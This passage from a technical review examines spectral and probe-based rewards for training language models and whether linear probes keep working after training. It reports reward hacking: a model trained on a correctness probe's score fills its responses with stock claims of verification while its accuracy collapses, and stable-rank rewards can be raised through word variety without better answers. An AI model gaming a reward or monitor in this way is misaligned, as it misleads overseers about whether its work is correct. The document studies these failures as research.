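stable rank ≤ 1 + V / ‖h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the mean of the token vectors and V is their average squared distance from it. When the shared mean is the leading direction, the stable rank can rise either because the tokens vary more around the mean or because the mean gets shorter.

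### Higher scores without better answers

A model trained with a frozen scorer can raise its stable rank only by writing different texts. One likely way is to vary its wording. In a simplified case where each distinct word has its own unit vector, perpendicular to all the others, the squared singular values are the word counts, and the stable rank is the length of the text in words divided by the count of its most frequent word. A 12-word text therefore scores 3 if its most frequent word occurs four times and 6 if that word occurs twice. Twelve different words score 12, even in random order.

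In this simplified model, an accurate explanation that repeats a technical term scores lower than a false one that replaces the term with synonyms. Real representations depend on context, so an actual scorer might not favor random words. Still, in 5,970 responses from a benchmark for reward models, Tang and Yang found that stable rank had a rank correlation of 0.24 with lexical diversity (the share of distinct tokens in a text) and −0.29 with the number of tokens. These correlations partly reflect the same effect, because longer texts usually repeat more words.

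Training a model on a score that penalizes repetition can improve it if it repeats itself. Once the repetition is gone, further variety can still raise the score without making answers more accurate or useful.

A loss differentiated through the activations can also change their mean. In the example with 100 tokens, halving the mean without changing the differences between tokens raises the stable rank from 1.98 to 4.92. The centered spectrum stays the same, and a linear classifier with an adjusted offset could separate the tokens exactly as well as before, so the higher score would reflect no new information about the text.

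With a frozen scorer, the model cannot change the mean in this way, because the activations for any particular text stay the same. It could still produce texts whose tokens have a smaller shared component in the original model. With a live scorer in GRPO, the mean might shrink through drift, but a change that raised the scores of all responses equally would not affect the advantages.

### What a KL penalty limits

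A KL penalty compares how likely the trained model and the reference model are to produce the same texts. For a distribution π, the divergence is

KL(π‖π₀) = E[log π(y) − log π₀(y)],

where the average is over texts from π. It is zero when both models give every text the same probability. For a fixed score R(y) and a penalty weight β, the expected reward minus β times the divergence is highest when

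π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β).

With β = 0.1, if one text scores 0.2 higher than another, its relative probability rises by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4. A larger β makes this factor smaller. The penalty therefore makes it harder for the policy to switch to texts that were very unlikely under the reference model, such as random words. But the factor depends only on the score, so a false answer gains as much as a true one with the same stable rank.

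This protection can be useful. Zhao and colleagues trained a model only on mathematics problems, with live self-certainty as the reward. In single runs, the model solved 8.1% of the problems in a coding benchmark when trained without a KL penalty and 15.3% when trained with a penalty weight of 0.005. Accuracy on held-out mathematics problems changed much less, from 59.8% to 61.2%.

The divergence does not include activations, so it does not limit them directly. Suppose the last layer's token vectors have an average squared component of 4 along one direction and 1 along a perpendicular one, which gives an uncentered stable rank of 1.25. Training could double the weaker component and halve the output weights that multiply it. Every next-token probability would stay the same and the divergence would be zero, but the stable rank would rise to 2. Rotating the representations and adjusting the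 output weights to match would also leave the divergence at zero, and would not change the spectrum.

Keeping the output weights fixed rules out these exact compensations in the last layer, but earlier layers can still change in ways that later layers cancel. For example, if three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 2, attention outputs 1 whether it weights them equally or puts all the weight on the middle token. Han and colleagues prove that different attention weights can give the same output whenever a response has enough tokens relative to the rank of its values.

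A representation can also move a long way along a direction that mainly affects unlikely tokens without increasing the divergence penalty much. For example, if a token has a probability of one in a million, adding 3 to its score before the softmax makes it about 20 times as likely but adds only about 0.00004 nats to the divergence at that position.

Training estimates the penalty only on responses to the training prompts, so the penalty does not directly constrain the model on other inputs. To limit drift in the activations themselves, developers would need to penalize changes in the activations on a chosen set of texts. Moalla and colleagues used this kind of penalty in their PPO agents.

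## Reinforcement-learning experiments with spectral rewards

Tang and Yang trained two small language models with no reward except the stable rank of their responses. VERL, ReLaX and Hidden-Align keep the usual reward for correct answers and add a term computed from hidden states. This term favors more varied representations in VERL and ReLaX, and more similar ones in Hidden-Align. All four methods reportedly improve accuracy on mathematics problems, so an improvement alone does not show which geometry is better.

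### Stable rank as a judge of responses

Before training anything, Tang and Yang tested whether stable rank agrees with existing judgments of quality. They used RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models with 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. For each prompt, they ran both responses through a language model, computed the stable rank of the last layer's token representations and chose the response with the higher value. With Qwen3-8B, this rule picked the preferred response 84.04% of the time, averaged over five categories.

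The experiments compared stable rank with prompting the same model to judge the responses. One prompt asks for a grade from 1 to 5. Another asks whether the response is good, and the probability of "Yes" is the score.

| Model | Stable rank | Grade from 1 to 5 | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0% | 83.7% | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 76.0% | 37.2% | 65.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 70.9% | 42.4% | 66.3% |
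| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 68.4% | 56.4% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 67.0% | 38.8% | 65.6% |

For Qwen3-8B, stable rank's lead over grading is 0.34 points, less than the sampling error of about 0.7 points for this many pairs. Three of the grading results are well below the 50% expected by chance, probably because the model often gave both responses the same grade and the evaluation counted ties as errors. A truncation test fits this explanation. When Tang and Yang cut each prompt and response to 128 tokens in total, stable rank's accuracy on code fell from about 88% to 25%. Missing information should push accuracy toward 50%, but many truncated pairs may have been identical and therefore tied. The probability of "Yes" rarely produces ties, so it is the fairer comparison, and stable rank beat it by 1.4 to 10.2 points.

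The results also varied between categories. With Llama, stable rank was right on only 43.9% of the safety pairs. With Phi, it was right on 54.6% of the mathematics pairs, compared with 97.1% for the probability of "Yes". Only the final layers carried a useful signal, and accuracy in the early and middle layers was close to chance.

### Why effective rank fails the same test

Tang and Yang argue that good responses spread information over many dimensions. They cite research on the "softmax bottleneck", according to which a model needs high-dimensional representations to predict natural language accurately. If this explained stable rank's success, other measures of dimensionality should work too, but they did much worse with Qwen3-8B.

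| Measure | Mathematics | Code | Safety | All five categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 84.3% | 88.4% | 76.2% | 84.0% |
| Directions needed for 95% of the variance | 28.0% | 70.0% | 45.5% | 61.9% |
| Effective rank | 12.8% | 76.1% | 36.4% | 54.5% |
| Smallest singular value divided by the largest | 13.0% | 28.5% | 31.3% | 36.0% |

On mathematics, choosing the response with the higher effective rank was usually wrong. If there were few ties, choosing the response with the lower effective rank would have been right about 87% of the time, more often than choosing by stable rank.

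Length could explain this. In the earlier example of 100 tokens with a cosine of 0.5 between any two, the stable rank is 1.98 and the effective rank, which Tang and Yang compute from the singular values, is 88. With 200 tokens, the stable rank barely changes, to 1.99, but the effective rank roughly doubles, to 179. If effective rank mostly tracks length, its result on mathematics suggests that the preferred solutions were usually shorter. Stable rank tends to be higher for short responses, so shorter preferred solutions could also explain part of its success on mathematics. Comparing both measures with a rule that always chooses the shorter response would test this, but Tang and Yang do not report such a comparison. Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because on code both measures usually favored the preferred response.

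The same problem affects their analysis of what stable rank captures. They compared stable rank with 37 properties of the text and found that it had a rank correlation of −0.37 with the number of sentences. They also embedded each sentence with a separate model to measure how smoothly the text moves from one sentence to the next. Stable rank tended to be lower when the similarity between neighboring sentences fluctuated (−0.36) and higher when all sentences were about equally relevant to the prompt (0.32).

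Tang and Yang interpret these correlations as a preference for coherent text. But a two-sentence response has only one pair of neighboring sentences, so its fluctuation is always zero, and short responses have fewer chances to drift. The paper reports no correlations that control for length. Stable rank also tended to be lower when the sentence embeddings varied more (−0.30), so responses with more dimensions by this measure did not tend to cover more varied content.

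### Training with SR-GRPO

SR-GRPO uses GRPO with a KL penalty and groups of eight responses per prompt. The reward for each response is the stable rank of its last-layer representations in the original model.

Tang and Yang trained only low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small matrices added to a model's fixed weights. The training code computes the reward with the adapters switched off, so the original model serves as a frozen scorer and no second copy is needed. The prompts came from SmolTalk2, a collection of varied instructions, and training lasted 300 to 400 steps.

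Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, small differences in reward can have a large effect. If seven responses have a stable rank of 2.00 and one has 2.01, the last gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as the only correct answer among eight would get in RLVR. Stable ranks almost never tie, so training almost always favors some responses over others.

The matrix also seems to differ from the one in the RewardBench test. The RewardBench matrix held only the response's tokens, but the training code uses every token except padding, which would include the prompt. The prompt's rows are the same for all eight responses, because a token's representation in these models does not depend on later text. When the prompt is long and the response is short, those rows could largely determine the score.

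The two models were Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. For comparison, Tang and Yang also trained each model with a reward model trained on preference data.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5, original | Qwen2.5, reward model | Qwen2.5, SR-GRPO | DeepSeek, original | DeepSeek, reward model | DeepSeek, SR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
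| GPQA (science) | 19.0 | 15.7 | 21.2 | 25.8 | 24.2 | 30.3 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 47.7 | 47.2 | 47.7 | 45.8 | 46.3 | 46.6 |
| MATH500 | 48.0 | 50.4 | 52.4 | 82.8 | 85.4 | 86.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 30.0 | 36.7 | 36.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 25.5 | 25.6 | 26.4 | 43.6 | 56.2 | 58.5 |
| AMC23 | 35.0 | 30.0 | 37.5 | 77.5 | 72.5 | 77.5 |
| Average of the four mathematics benchmarks | 28.0 | 27.3 | 32.4 | 58.5 | 62.7 | 64.7 |

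According to the abstract, SR-GRPO improves the Qwen2.5 model by 10% on science and general knowledge and by 19% on mathematics. Both figures are relative to the version trained with the reward model, and that version was worse than the original model. Compared with the original, the gains are 1.2 points (4%) and 4.4 points (16%).

More than half of the gain in mathematics comes from AIME, a competition with 30 problems a year, where the model solved four problems instead of one. Without AIME, the average rises by 2.6 points. The same model also solved four AIME problems when trained to score its own answers from 1 to 5.

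For the DeepSeek model, 60% of the gain comes from OlympiadBench, where the score rose by 14.9 points. But all the other rewards Tang and Yang tested, including the likelihood of the response under the model, also raised this score, by 11.4 to 13.6 points. Most of the improvement on OlympiadBench therefore does not depend on stable rank.

On WildBench, where another language model judges open-ended conversations, SR-GRPO raised the Elo ratings by 26 and 19 points. On the usual Elo scale, these gains correspond to winning about 54% and 53% of comparisons with the original models.

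### What sampling achieves without training

Tang and Yang also used stable rank to select responses without training. They sampled up to 16 responses from a model and compared the one with the highest stable rank against one chosen at random. The table shows average accuracy on five of the benchmarks above, leaving out AIME.

| Model | Most likely token at each step | Random choice of 16 | Highest stable rank of 16 |
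|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 35.0% | 36.3% | 41.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 35.7% | 34.7% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 22.0% | 19.8% | 26.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 55.1% | 57.8% | 60.7% |

Selection by stable rank beat random choice for all four models, by 2.9 to 6.7 points. This comparison is better evidence than the training results, because the candidates come from the same model and only the selection rule differs. Selection by stable rank also beat greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, by 3.0 to 6.0 points. The abstract gives an average gain of 11.3 percentage points, which matches neither these differences nor the average relative gain of 14%.

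The random choices also show how noisy the small benchmarks are. Choosing at random from a group of samples is the same as drawing one sample, so the group's size should not affect the score. Yet the Qwen2.5 model scored 27.5% on AMC23 with four samples, 25.0% with eight and 40.0% with sixteen. Chance alone therefore produced a difference of six problems out of 40, whereas SR-GRPO improved the AMC23 score by one problem.

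Random samples from the original DeepSeek model scored 51.9% to 55.1% on OlympiadBench, compared with 43.6% for greedy decoding. Random samples from the original Qwen2.5 model scored 51.0% to 55.2% on MATH500, compared with 48.0% for greedy decoding and 52.4% after SR-GRPO. The training experiment's scores for the original models are the same as these greedy scores, so some of the apparent effect of training may come from correcting a weakness of greedy decoding. Repetition is a plausible candidate, because greedy decoding can get stuck in loops and stable rank penalizes loops heavily. One of Tang and Yang's examples of a response with low stable rank repeats "Image >" over and over.

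Over the five benchmarks in the table, SR-GRPO scored 37.0% with the Qwen2.5 model and 59.8% with the DeepSeek model, which is 0.7 to 3.5 points above random samples from the untrained models.

A run with random rewards would show how much of this remaining gain depends on stable rank, but Tang and Yang did not include one. Chen et al. (*Exploration vs Exploitation*, 2026) studied RLVR with spurious rewards, which do not reflect whether an answer is right. They concluded that such rewards can improve performance even when the test problems have not leaked into the training data. They also found that clipping under these rewards lowers entropy, making a model's outputs more deterministic, but that lower entropy alone was not enough to improve performance.

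### VERL

In *Semantic-Space Exploration and Exploitation in RLVR for LLM Reasoning*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) adjust the advantages in VERL using three quantities that they track as a response grows. The effective rank of the hidden states represents exploration, and its rate of change, which they call velocity, represents exploitation. The rate of change of velocity, called acceleration, determines the weights of the other two in an additional advantage.

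For example, if the effective rank were 40, 60 and 90 at three successive points, the differences would be 20 and 30, and the second difference would be 10. VERL also smooths the differences. As in the length example above, effective rank tends to grow as a response gets longer, so a positive velocity does not necessarily mean the model is making progress on the problem.

Huang and colleagues found almost no correlation between effective rank and its velocity, and inferred that a model can improve at both exploration and exploitation, which researchers often describe as a trade-off. This shows that the two statistics vary independently, but not that they measure exploration and exploitation. According to the project page, *Beyond the Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off*, incorrect responses sometimes had high effective rank or velocity, whereas acceleration consistently distinguished correct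 responses from incorrect ones. This fits the weak performance of effective rank on RewardBench.

VERL improved results for Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, with GRPO and PPO. The largest gain was 21.4 points, on questions from the 2024 Gaokao, China's university entrance examination. Accuracy improved both with a single attempt and with several attempts per problem. The additional advantage favors certain geometry, but it also changes the size of the update for each response. Shuffling the same bonuses among the responses would help separate these effects.

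### ReLaX

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ReLaX*, measure how hidden states change from one token to the next. They first map each last-layer state x to 50 numbers, g(x) = sigmoid(Wx). For each response, they then find the matrix K that best predicts the next state from the current one, by minimizing

Σₜ ‖g(xₜ₊₁) − K g(xₜ)‖².

The eigenvalues of K describe patterns that grow, fade or oscillate along the response. Dynamic spectral dispersion (DSD) is the variance of the eigenvalues' magnitudes. ReLaX fits W at the start of training and keeps it fixed, but computes DSD from the current model's activations. Unlike the reward in SR-GRPO, DSD is a differentiable term in the training objective, so its gradient passes directly through the activations.

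DSD can rise as rank falls. If four eigenvalues all have magnitude 1, K has full rank but DSD is zero. If two of them drop to zero, the rank falls to 2 and DSD rises to 0.25. A measure such as stable rank would instead be highest for a flat spectrum. Zhang and colleagues interpret high DSD as a sign of flexible internal computation.

During ordinary GRPO training, both DSD and the randomness of the model's token choices fell quickly in the first 50 steps. ReLaX kept both higher and improved accuracy. The table shows averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

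| Starting model | GRPO | ReLaX |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.4% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.6% | 50.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.9% | 57.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 27.1% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.1% | 52.4% |

The paper gives lower averages for the three Qwen2.5 models because it divides the sum of six scores by seven. Zhang and colleagues added the Llama and Qwen3 models because of concerns that test problems had leaked into Qwen2.5's training data. The GRPO results for the two 7-billion-parameter models come from another research project, so other differences in training could contribute to the gap.

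The method needed two safeguards. The DSD term applies only to responses with a positive advantage, and a KL penalty applies to responses whose DSD exceeds a threshold. When Zhang and colleagues applied the DSD term to all responses, training collapsed and the model ended up worse than before training. When they removed the threshold, DSD grew without limit and training collapsed after about 50 steps. Increasing the term's weight tenfold also hurt performance.

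The default threshold is a DSD of 10. A variance of 10 requires at least one eigenvalue with a magnitude above 6, which describes a pattern that grows more than sixfold with every token. The 50 numbers all lie between 0 and 1, so no real pattern can keep growing that fast. Very high values may therefore reflect an unstable fit of K rather than richer computation.

Other results also suggest that raising DSD is not enough to improve accuracy. The DSD of an individual response did not correlate strongly with whether the response was correct. In models that process images and text, a bonus for more random token choices raised DSD but lowered accuracy.

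*SD-E2* (Mishra, Lukas and Lahlou, 2026) rewards variety in the solution strategies a model uses. A frozen sentence-embedding model scores how many distinct strategies the model's reasoning contains and how dissimilar they are. Like the reward in SR-GRPO, this one depends only on the text.

### Hidden-Align and its opposite

Wang and colleagues added Hidden-Align to DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Besides the 4-billion-parameter model described earlier, they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model, whose average accuracy rose by 3.8 points, and a 14-billion-parameter model, whose average accuracy rose by 5.4 points. The chance of finding a correct answer in several attempts generally rose too, so the more similar representations did not make the models worse at finding varied solutions.

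If the benefit comes from alignment, pushing the representations apart should lower accuracy. Wang and colleagues tried several alternatives on the 4-billion-parameter model, keeping the weight at 0.001, and measured average accuracy on four benchmarks.

| Added loss | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 41.7% |
| Pull correct responses together | 49.7% |
| Pull all responses together | 42.6% |
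| Push all responses apart | 45.3% |
| Push incorrect responses apart | 44.4% |
| Pull correct responses together and push all responses apart | 39.9% |

Pushing all responses apart also improved accuracy on each of the four benchmarks. The two opposite losses each helped alone, but combining them lowered accuracy below the 41.7% baseline. If they had simply canceled each other out, accuracy should have stayed close to the baseline. The paper gives a single result for each setting, so differences of a few points may be variation between runs.

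The main result is also sensitive to the weight of the loss. Accuracy was 43.8% at half the chosen weight and 40.4% at five times it, and training diverged at ten times. Applying the loss to an earlier layer or another position gave accuracies between 41.0% and 44.2%. The chosen configuration was at least 5 percentage points better than any other setting of the alignment loss on its own. The improvement at three model sizes is evidence that the result was not due to a lucky run, but these experiments do not support a general rule that either similar or varied representations improve reasoning.

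### Conflicting measurements of rank under RLVR

The following findings about rank in reinforcement learning concern different objects. According to the project page for VERL, effective rank rises along with accuracy during training. Li and colleagues found that it fell during the RLVR stage of Tülu. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the improvement in reasoning to rank-1 components of the model's parameters.

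| Source | Text | Quantity | Change during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Fixed web texts | Effective rank of the last token's representation across texts | Falls |
| Huang and colleagues | The model's own responses | Effective rank across a dataset | Rises with accuracy |
| Zhang and colleagues | The model's own responses | DSD within a response | Falls early in GRPO |
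| Wang and colleagues | The model's own correct responses | Cosine between responses just before the answer | Rises at first, then drops sharply after 400 steps |
| Ye and colleagues | None | Rank-1 components of the parameters | Account for most of the improvement |

Measurements on a model's own responses also reflect changes in what it writes, so they can move in the opposite direction from measurements on fixed text. Suppose training raises the cosine between any two tokens from 0.5 to 0.6 and doubles response length from 100 to 200 tokens. The effective rank then falls from 88 to 84 on a fixed 100-token text but rises from 88 to 172 on the model's own responses. The results for Tülu and VERL could therefore both be correct, although they also come from different models and training procedures.

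A low-rank change to a layer's weights can still raise the effective rank of its outputs. For example, if a layer multiplies two independent inputs, each with variance 1, by 2 and 1 respectively, its outputs have variances of 4 and 1 and an effective rank of 1.65. A rank-1 update that raises the second multiplier to 2 makes both variances 4 and raises the effective rank to 2.

To resolve the conflict, researchers could compute one measure for the model before and after RLVR, using the same texts cut to the same number of tokens.

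### Measurements still missing

Tang and Yang do not report the stable rank of their trained models' responses or the spectrum of those models' activations. Because the scorer is frozen, the reward does not measure the trained model's activations. Zhang et al. and Wang et al. track their measures during training, but on responses that change as the model learns.

None of these three papers tests linear probes before and after training, so they do not show whether probes still work on the trained models.

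The training runs were also short. AdamW, the optimizer Tang and Yang used, typically changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step, so with a peak rate of 0.000001 and at most 400 steps, the adapter weights are very unlikely to have moved by more than 0.0004. Zhao and colleagues' model took about 100 steps to learn to exploit a frozen self-certainty score, but this number depends on the learning rate and on how easy the reward is to exploit. Wang and colleagues trained for longer and found that accuracy peaked after 160 to 200 steps, then gradually declined, both with and without Hidden-Align. They report the best checkpoint from each run, so the improvements in their tables do not describe the models at the end of training.

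## What happens to linear probes

Without probe tests on models trained with spectral rewards, the evidence is indirect. Simple geometry shows how a probe can respond when the spectrum changes. Several experiments have also used rewards computed from activations, but those rewards were based on a probe's score or a single feature rather than a spectrum.

### A spectrum does not determine a probe's accuracy

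Suppose two equally common classes have means at −1 and 1 on the first of two axes, and Gaussian noise with variance 1 on both axes. The class difference adds 1 to the variance on the first axis, so the covariance matrix has eigenvalues 2 and 1, and the stable rank is 1.5.

The best linear probe reads the first axis. A common measure of a probe's quality is the AUC, also written AUROC. It is the probability that a random member of the positive class scores higher than a random member of the negative class, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the scores are Gaussian with the same variance in both classes,

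AUC = Φ(d′/√2),

where d′ is the distance between the class means divided by the standard deviation within a class, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Here d′ is 2 and the AUC is 0.92.

A rotation Q turns the covariance matrix C into QCQᵀ, which has the same eigenvalues. Spectral measures therefore can't detect a rotation, but it can make a fixed probe fail. After a rotation by 60 degrees, the class means are half as far apart along the old axis, since cos 60° = 0.5. The fixed probe's d′ falls from 2 to 1 and its AUC from 0.92 to 0.76. Refitting the probe along the new direction restores the AUC to 0.92.

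| Change | Eigenvalues | Stable rank | AUC, fixed probe | AUC, refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 1.5 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Rotate everything by 60° | (2, 1) | 1.5 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Replace the class difference with noise | (2, 1) | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shrink the first axis by a factor of √2 | (1, 1) | 2 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Add variance 1 on the second axis | (2, 2) | 2 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
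| Remove the class difference | (1, 1) | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last three changes all raise the stable rank to 2, the maximum in two dimensions. Shrinking the first axis shrinks the class difference and the noise equally, and the noise on the second axis does not affect a probe that ignores that axis. Removing the class difference, however, leaves nothing for a probe to find. Effective rank would not distinguish these cases either, because it rises from 1.89 to 2 in all three.

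The reason is that the covariance matrix mixes two quantities that matter separately to a probe. If Δ is the difference between the class means and S is the covariance within each class, then

C = S + ¼ΔΔᵀ, but the best linear probe has d′² = ΔᵀS⁻¹Δ.

The eigenvalues of C do not show how much of the variance comes from Δ. This is consistent with Balestriero and LeCun's theorem that a flat spectrum is best for linear probes, because the theorem concerns the worst case over tasks that depend on the embedding, not one particular label.

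### Moved, lost and nonlinear information

Comparing a fixed probe with a refitted one helps show why the fixed probe failed. If the refitted probe works, the information is still there but its direction has moved. If the refitted probe fails too, the information may be gone, or it may be in a form that no linear probe can read.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, call these cases drift, erasure and nonlinear encoding. In a simple example of nonlinear encoding, one class lies at the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the other at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes have a mean of zero, and every linear probe has an AUC of 0.5. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 in the first class and −1 in the second, so a quadratic probe separates them perfectly. The overall covariance matrix is the identity, so the stable rank is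 as high as possible. In vision models, Fel and colleagues found that two methods of removing a concept from the representations could leave information that a quadratic probe recovered.

A fixed probe can also fail without any loss of AUC, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every representation in the two-class example moves by −2 along the first axis, the AUC stays at 0.92 and the centered spectrum does not change. But the share of positive examples that score above the probe's original threshold of zero falls from 84% to 16%.

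### Fixed probes after ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning often rotates representations without doing much harm to fixed probes. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models to detect harmful requests. The training data, XSTest, contains 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that use similar alarming words, such as questions about killing a Python process and killing a person. Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to two models trained from the same base: a reasoning model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1 outputs and the developer's chat model. The table gives the AUC on types of prompt that were not in the probe's training data.

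| Base model | Base model's probe on the base | Same probe, reasoning model | Refitted probe, reasoning model | Same probe, chat model | Refitted probe, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

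The direction from the mean safe prompt to the mean unsafe prompt rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the fixed probe's AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. This is partly because moderate rotations reduce the AUC only slightly. Since cos 35° is 0.82, a rotation of 35 degrees would lower the AUC from 0.92 to 0.88 in the two-class example. The fine-tuned models also separated the two kinds of prompt slightly better than their base models did, which offset some of the loss. The fixed probe's AUC was still 0.006 to 0.033 lower than a refitted probe's in all eight cases.

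On the reasoning models, the fixed probes also kept 88% to 98% of the refitted probe's d′, more than the 82% to 86% that the cosine rule predicts from the angle alone. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was in directions that the probe does not read. The chat models showed no consistent difference of this kind.

These models were trained with supervised fine-tuning or a full post-training process, so the results do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Tsatsos also examined checkpoints trained by reinforcement learning alone, but they had changed too little to test whether a probe still works after a large change. The average cosine similarity between a prompt's activations before and after training was at least 0.9998, and the fixed probe's AUC moved by at most 0.002.

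The token position of the probe also matters. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied how models represent the authorship of a text. At the tokens of the text itself, moving a probe between the base and the post-trained model lowered d′ by at most 0.15 on average at any depth, which would reduce the AUC from 0.92 to 0.90 for a probe with a d′ of 2. At the final position, where the model forms its answer, even probes trained and tested on the same version of a model did worse after post-training in four of six model families, on at least one collection of texts. In those cases, less of the information was linearly readable, so refitting the probe would not have fully restored its performance.

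Fixed probes can fail even if the network's weights stay the same. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), a probe fitted with one prompt scored 0.77 to 0.83 with that prompt, but 0.16 to 0.73 after researchers adapted the prompt to the task. Padding of the same length lowered the scores similarly. Reinforcement learning often changes the length of a model's responses, so a probe that fails on new responses might still work on the old texts.

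### A correctness probe used as the reward

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford course project, compared ordinary reinforcement learning with training on a probe's score. The task was Countdown, in which a model must use each of three or four numbers once in an equation that equals a target. A program gives 1 point for a correct equation, 0.1 for a readable but wrong one and 0 for anything else.

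Yeung and Ramaswamy trained a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters for 100 steps, with the program's score as the reward. They used RLOO, a method similar to GRPO that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. Before and after training, they fitted a linear probe on the activations at the end of the model's reasoning to predict whether the answer that followed would be correct.

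The AUROC of a correctness probe refitted to each model rose from 0.912 before training to 0.982 after. The original probe, applied unchanged to the trained model, scored 0.953, higher than on the model it was fitted to. Training on correct answers therefore shifted the probe's direction slightly but made correctness easier to detect. Part of the increase may come from the texts, because each model wrote its own responses, and the trained model's right and wrong responses may be easier to tell apart.

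The probe was useful for choosing between finished responses. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

Yeung and Ramaswamy then used the probe's estimated probability of a correct answer as the only reward, apart from a small KL penalty. They did one run starting from the model already trained on the program's score and another starting from the fine-tuned model.

| | From the outcome-trained model | From the fine-tuned model |
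|---|---|---|
| Probe score during training | 0.45 → 0.99 | 0.47 → 0.99 |
| Program's score during training | 0.57 → 0.32 | 0.30 → 0.17 |
| Accuracy of the first answer on new problems | 55.0% → 23.6% | 29.0% → 7.3% |

The project reports a loss of 25 points in the first run and 22 in the second, but these figures come from different measures. The first is the drop in the program's score, and the second is the drop in first-answer accuracy. First-answer accuracy dropped 31 points in the first run.

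Someone who checked only the first 40 steps of the first run could have missed the failure. Over those steps, the probe score rose from 0.45 to 0.69, while the program's score fell only from 0.57 to 0.53. By step 60, the probe score was 0.95 and the program's score was 0.39.

The responses show how the model raised its score. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven kinds of stock phrasing, such as "step by step" and claims to have verified the answer. After ordinary training, 15% of responses contained at least three of them, and the count correlated with correctness at 0.32. At the end of the second run, every response contained at least three, and the correlation was 0.03. Given the numbers 62, 58, 89 and 68 and a target of 25, the model offered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84.

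The probe was trained on responses in which orderly writing and correct arithmetic tended to occur together, so its direction probably mixed the two. A small model can add orderly phrasing much more easily than it can improve its arithmetic. The exploits also differed between the two runs. The first model wrote many answers in each response, while the second committed to one early.

### Whether the model uses the probe's direction

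A high AUROC shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, Yeung and Ramaswamy used steering, which adds a vector to the activations while the model runs. At the end of the reasoning, they added either the probe's direction or a random direction of the same length, then let the model finish its response. If the network relies on the probe's direction, adding it should affect accuracy differently from adding a random one.

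On the outcome-trained model, using the probe's direction instead of a random one changed accuracy by −7, +2 and −3 points at three strengths. After training on the probe's score, the differences were +4, +8 and −5 points. Another direction that predicted correctness, but which training had not rewarded, gave differences between −2 and 0. Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that optimization had made the rewarded direction partly causal.

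The evidence for this conclusion is weak. With about 100 partial responses per condition, 8 points is only about 1.4 standard errors if the conditions are independent samples. Most of the difference also comes from the random direction lowering accuracy. At that strength, accuracy was 25.3% with the probe's direction, 23.7% with no steering and 17.0% with the random direction, so the probe's direction improved on no steering by only 1.6 points.

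### Limiting the probe's influence

Yeung and Ramaswamy also propose three ways to combine the probe with the checking program. One is to multiply their scores, so a wrong answer earns at most 0.1, however high its probe score. Another is to sample eight responses, keep the four with the highest probe scores and reward those four using only the program's score.

Neither design caused a collapse. First-answer accuracy was 61.1% with multiplication and 59.8% with selection, compared with 58.3% for ordinary training. These gains were not statistically significant when the analysis used one response per problem. Selection also halved the average number of answers per response, from 1.83 to 0.91.

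The remaining design uses the probe only as a baseline. The program's score is the reward, and the baseline is the average probe score of the other responses in the group instead of their average reward. This baseline does not depend on the response being scored, so it does not change the expected gradient. Yeung and Ramaswamy did not run this version.

They conclude that results improve as the probe's influence on the update becomes less direct. But every design that worked also included the true score, and both runs that failed left it out, so the experiments cannot show whether the less direct influence or the true score made the difference. The safer designs also cannot be used for tasks that no program can check, which is where a reward from activations would be most useful.

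### RLFR

Checking facts in long answers is one such task, and Prasad and colleagues chose it for their method, Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR). The method uses separate probes for monitoring and rewards. The monitoring probes find factual claims in a response and estimate whether each one is false. When they flag a claim, the model keeps, retracts or corrects it. Two reward probes then score the retractions and corrections.

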